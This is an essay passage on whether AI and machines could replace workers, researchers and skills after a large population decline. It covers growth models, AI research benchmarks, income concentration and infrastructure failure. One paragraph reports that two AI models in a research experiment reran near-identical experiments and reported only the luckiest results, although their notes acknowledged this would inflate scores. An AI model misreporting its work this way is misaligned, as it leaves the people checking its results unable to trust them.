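Yango's production formula gives an idea of how hard it would be to replace nine-tenths of the workers. The table shows how much AI capital the country would need to keep its total output unchanged if it also kept all its ordinary capital. Yango did not simulate a shrinking population. The model also assumes constant returns to scale and a number of firms proportional to population, so it leaves out most of what makes a large decline difficult.

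| Elasticity of substitution | AI capital needed, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | About 7,000 times as much |
| 2 | 13 times as much |
| No limit (AI can do everything workers do) | 4.5 times as much |

Most of the estimates Yango cites for machines in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7, though one is about 1.3. If AI were like other machines, it could not replace most of the workforce, because the remaining people would be too busy with the tasks machines do badly. AI may well be more flexible, but nobody has measured this over such a large range. Yango also assumes a generous starting share of income for AI. AI capital earns about 14 per cent of all income in the model, while Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, estimates that about 2 per cent of American output goes to computers of every kind.

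However, a tenth of the people need only a tenth of the output to live as well as before. They need machines mainly for jobs that take a minimum crew and for services that need a minimum number of customers. Medieval Egypt's large canals and dikes took 120,000 men to maintain. If an excavator moves 500 cubic metres of earth a day, about 330 excavators could do the same work. If machines did most of the staff's work at the cinema in the earlier example and cut its yearly cost from 60,000 to 20,000, the cinema would need 1,000 residents instead of 3,000.

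But a few hundred drivers can maintain the canals only while a factory somewhere makes excavators and spare parts, and that factory needs enough customers to stay open. With machines, the minimum population often applies to a whole country or the whole world instead of the local area.

AI systems are not yet reliable replacements for office workers either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

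### When would new ideas stop depending on population?

To include AI in Jones's model of discovery, add its research effort to the number of people:

growth rate of knowledge = *α*(*N* + *M*) ÷ *A*^*β*

As before, *N* is the number of people, *A* is knowledge and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *M* is the number of people who would discover as much as the AI systems do.

If AI only helps human researchers, *M* shrinks along with *N*, and living standards still have a ceiling when the population shrinks forever. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive, the ceiling in the earlier example would rise from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's level.

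If AI does a share *s* of research work and takes up none of the researchers' time, each researcher can get through 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much. AI would therefore have to do half the work to offset a halving of the number of researchers, and 90 per cent to offset a fall to a tenth of the original number.

If AI can do all of the work, research effort depends on the number of computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that if research effort grew fivefold every year once AI contributed as much as people, technology would become about 50 times as productive within a decade. That much progress would normally take more than 300 years. If research effort grew that fast, population would hardly matter, because a world that began with a tenth as much research effort would be only about 17 months behind.

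A shrinking workforce produces less to pay for the computers with, though. If *β* is 3, research effort has to grow by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent that knowledge grows, or progress slows. In the imaginary country, where capital earns 30 per cent of income, 1 per cent more knowledge raises total output by only about 1.4 per cent, even after owners have added capital. Research spending would fall short of what is needed, and progress would fade even if AI did all the research.

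This changes if machines do most of the other work too. Once capital earns more than two-thirds of income, 1 per cent more knowledge raises output by more than 3 per cent, which can pay for the extra research. Population then no longer limits progress, provided progress is fast enough at the start to make up for the loss of workers. (If computers become cheaper faster than other things, a smaller share is enough.)

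*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines the extreme case, in which AI can do any job. An economy can then use its output to build more AI workers, and standard growth models predict that growth will keep accelerating. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a milder case, in which research relies more on computers and less on people. Growth is then permanently higher because investment can increase the number of computers. But the paper's model assumes steady population growth, so its result may not hold for a shrinking population.

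Progress could also slow for reasons that have little to do with the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some experiments have to follow one another. For example, a trial of a drug to prevent dementia takes years, however many researchers there are. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), automating research speeds up discovery at first, but past a certain point more automation slows discovery because researchers combine ideas that are too similar.

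### How much research can AI do now?

OpenAI gives some of its research tasks to AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

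Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. By the rule above, this would offset the loss of about a quarter of the company's researchers. The true offset must be smaller, because people still supervise the work. The estimate also covers only AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, while biologists and engineers have more to do in laboratories and workshops.

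AI has gone further in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The company withdrew the three because of a sign error. Many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to judge each result by hand, and this makes mathematics unusually suitable for AI.

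AI has done worse where results are harder to judge. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new method for training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. At equal training times, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by reusing older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

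Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results, although they had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the scores. A human expert therefore had to check everything. If every AI result needs this kind of check, the number of experts will still limit progress after a large population decline. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and argues that most tests overrate AI because they use tasks with easily checked answers.

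These failures are weak evidence about a decline that takes more than a century. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's researchers sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people, but they say an AI agent helped produce key ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI may well do most research long before low birth rates could reduce the population tenfold, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it could replace most researchers if they disappeared tomorrow.

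### Could machines keep skills alive?

People usually learn less from a written record than from a teacher, but an AI tutor that answers questions and corrects mistakes might teach almost as well as a person. In the earlier example based on Henrich's model, learning from a book left average skill 3.1 below its old level. If an AI tutor reduced the difficulty of learning from 12 to 9 on the same scale, average skill would be only 0.1 below the old level.

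AI could also help a small town that has lost the only person who could repair a certain machine. With step-by-step guidance, another mechanic might be able to repair it.

But an AI system that learned from documents lacks whatever nobody wrote down, such as some of the knowledge needed to make the warhead material Fogbank. Owen and Bye's experiment also shows that written instructions may not be enough. Newer models had probably seen the paper on the human training method, and Fable 5 received its full text in a separate test, but they still did not match the original result.

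Machines would preserve more skills if they learned each job while skilled people were still doing it. Once one robot can weld a joint, others of the same kind can use its program, and the skill no longer depends on the number of welders. But if people then stop welding, the skill exists only in the machines. This is especially risky for chipmaking, because the machines that preserve the skill need chips themselves. A smaller society would be wise to keep some people in practice, even where robots do the job better.

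### Who buys what the machines make?

*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) notes that planners usually use the number of people to measure demand for services and the tax base. A machine that replaces a worker adds to supply but does not replace the worker as a customer. The machine does create some demand, because it needs electricity, spare parts and eventually a replacement, but firms order these because they expect someone to buy the shoes or furniture it makes.

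Richer customers can partly make up for missing ones. In the earlier example, a world of 800 million people has 800 patients with a very rare disease, and a drug for it would have to earn 1.25 million per patient, instead of 200,000, to cover its development cost. If machines made everyone six times as rich, insurers could probably afford that.

Machines can take the place of the missing people only if most people share in the income. Suppose machines produce most of the output in a country of a million people, and total income is 50 billion. The table compares an even distribution with one in which a hundred owners receive 80 per cent.

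| | Even distribution | A hundred owners receive 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Income of each owner | 50,000 | 400 million |
| Income of everyone else | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| People who can afford a washing machine, if this takes an income of 20,000 | 1 million | 100 |

Output per head is the same in both cases, but in the second nobody could make a living selling washing machines. The owners might buy yachts, private hospitals or more robots. Similarly, in early medieval England a ruler could have superb gold jewellery while farmers had no wheel-made pots.

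Income need not become this concentrated. Jones points out that computers' share of American output fell from about 3 to 2 per cent over 25 years, because their prices fell faster than purchases grew. If AI follows the same path, most income could go to whatever remains scarce, including work that only people can do or that customers want people to do. If machines could do everything, scarcity of human work would be a much weaker protection against concentrated income. Jones thinks there would then be plenty to share, and that sharing it would be more a political problem than an economic one.

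If machines could do the missing people's work, a shortage of labour might no longer help workers. English labourers earned more after the Black Death because landlords competed for them. A landlord with robots would not have to compete, so the survivors' incomes would depend more on whether they owned machines or could vote to tax them.

Taxes would have to change in any case. The pension scheme described earlier needed 37 per cent of wages in a shrinking population, which is 22 per cent of all income if wages make up 60 per cent of it. If the wage share halved while total income and pensions stayed the same, the scheme would need 74 per cent of wages, so the government would have to tax the owners of machines instead.

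A government could spend this revenue itself or pay it out to citizens. If it did most of the buying, it could keep large industries going, as the Roman army did for the potters of Crambeck. But those potters lost their best customer when the army's pay stopped. Payments to citizens would make industries less dependent on a single buyer and would let people decide what was worth making.

### Do forecasts of AI depend on population too?

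Forecasts of AI progress usually extrapolate recent trends in computing power, spending and research effort. These trends arose in a world of eight billion people, with a huge number of potential users, a worldwide market for chips and a large pool of engineers, so Lucas's warning applies to these forecasts too.

The number of users matters because developing a new AI model is a fixed cost. Suppose a model costs 10 billion to develop, and each user brings in 20 a year before development costs. A company with a billion users earns 20 billion a year, enough to develop two new models a year. With 100 million users it earns 2 billion, enough for one new model every five years. It could charge more, but some users would leave. Running an existing model is much cheaper, so a small population could go on using AI that it could not have afforded to develop.

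AI could make up for some of the lost demand for chips. To keep the market at its present size, 800 million people would each have to spend 1,000 dollars a year, or 7 per cent of today's average income, instead of 100. That is a lot for phones and laptops, but it might be reasonable if the chips also automated much of the work. The market for chips would then depend less on the number of people and more on how much they automate. The higher spending per person would also help cover the fixed costs of chipmaking.

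The supply of specialists is less certain. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. This suggests AI can replace some of the people who develop it, but the question was hypothetical, and the median respondent would still have kept most of their team.

### A slow decline

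A decline caused by low birth rates gives machines plenty of time to replace the missing workers. At a fertility rate of 1.3, machines would have to take over about 1.6 per cent of the remaining work each year to keep total output steady. Claude's role at Anthropic grew far faster than that, though in only one kind of work.

Even a cautious forecast leaves enough time for machines to replace the missing people. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* describes Jones's argument that AI will have only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. A country shrinking by 1.6 per cent a year would still have 72 per cent of its people after twenty years. Jones also notes that electricity took decades to change factories, because firms had to redesign them. If AI's effects were delayed by forty years, the country would still have just over half its people.

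The greater risk in a slow decline is that AI progress stalls before machines can do most of the work. AI companies would then have a shrinking market but still need many people to develop their product. People could avoid this by spending more on AI and chips while there are still plenty of customers and engineers.

### A sudden decline

If an epidemic or a war killed nine-tenths of the world's people within two years, the survivors would have far more machines than they could use. The immediate problem would be keeping the power on. A country might have ten power stations, each with 50 operators and a minimum crew of 30. After the disaster, each would have about five operators left, so none could run. If all 50 surviving operators worked at one station, they could supply a tenth of the old demand, which might be enough. But they would have to arrange this quickly, find fuel and disconnect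 most of the grid. Data centres usually store only a few days' fuel, so AI might stop working just when people needed its advice.

If the survivors did restore power, they would have some time before they needed new chips. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a tenth of the remaining computers fail each year and nobody makes new ones.

| Years after the disaster | Computers left | Computers per survivor (before = 1) |
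|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 5 | 59% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 22 | 10% | 1.0 |

The number of computers per person would take about 22 years to fall below its pre-decline level, or about ten years if a fifth of the computers failed each year.

Restarting chip production in that time would be very hard. A speciality with 20 people has a 12 per cent chance of losing all of them if nine in ten people die at random. Advanced chips depend on hundreds of specialities in several countries, so the survivors would almost certainly have to relearn some of them. They could make simpler chips first, and AI could help if it was still running.

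Forecasts of AI progress would be useless after such a disaster, because companies would have lost most of their users and engineers at once and could not count on new chips. The outcome could be very different if robots could already run power stations and chip plants with little help. An epidemic would leave the robots intact, and the survivors would mainly have to supply them with fuel and materials.
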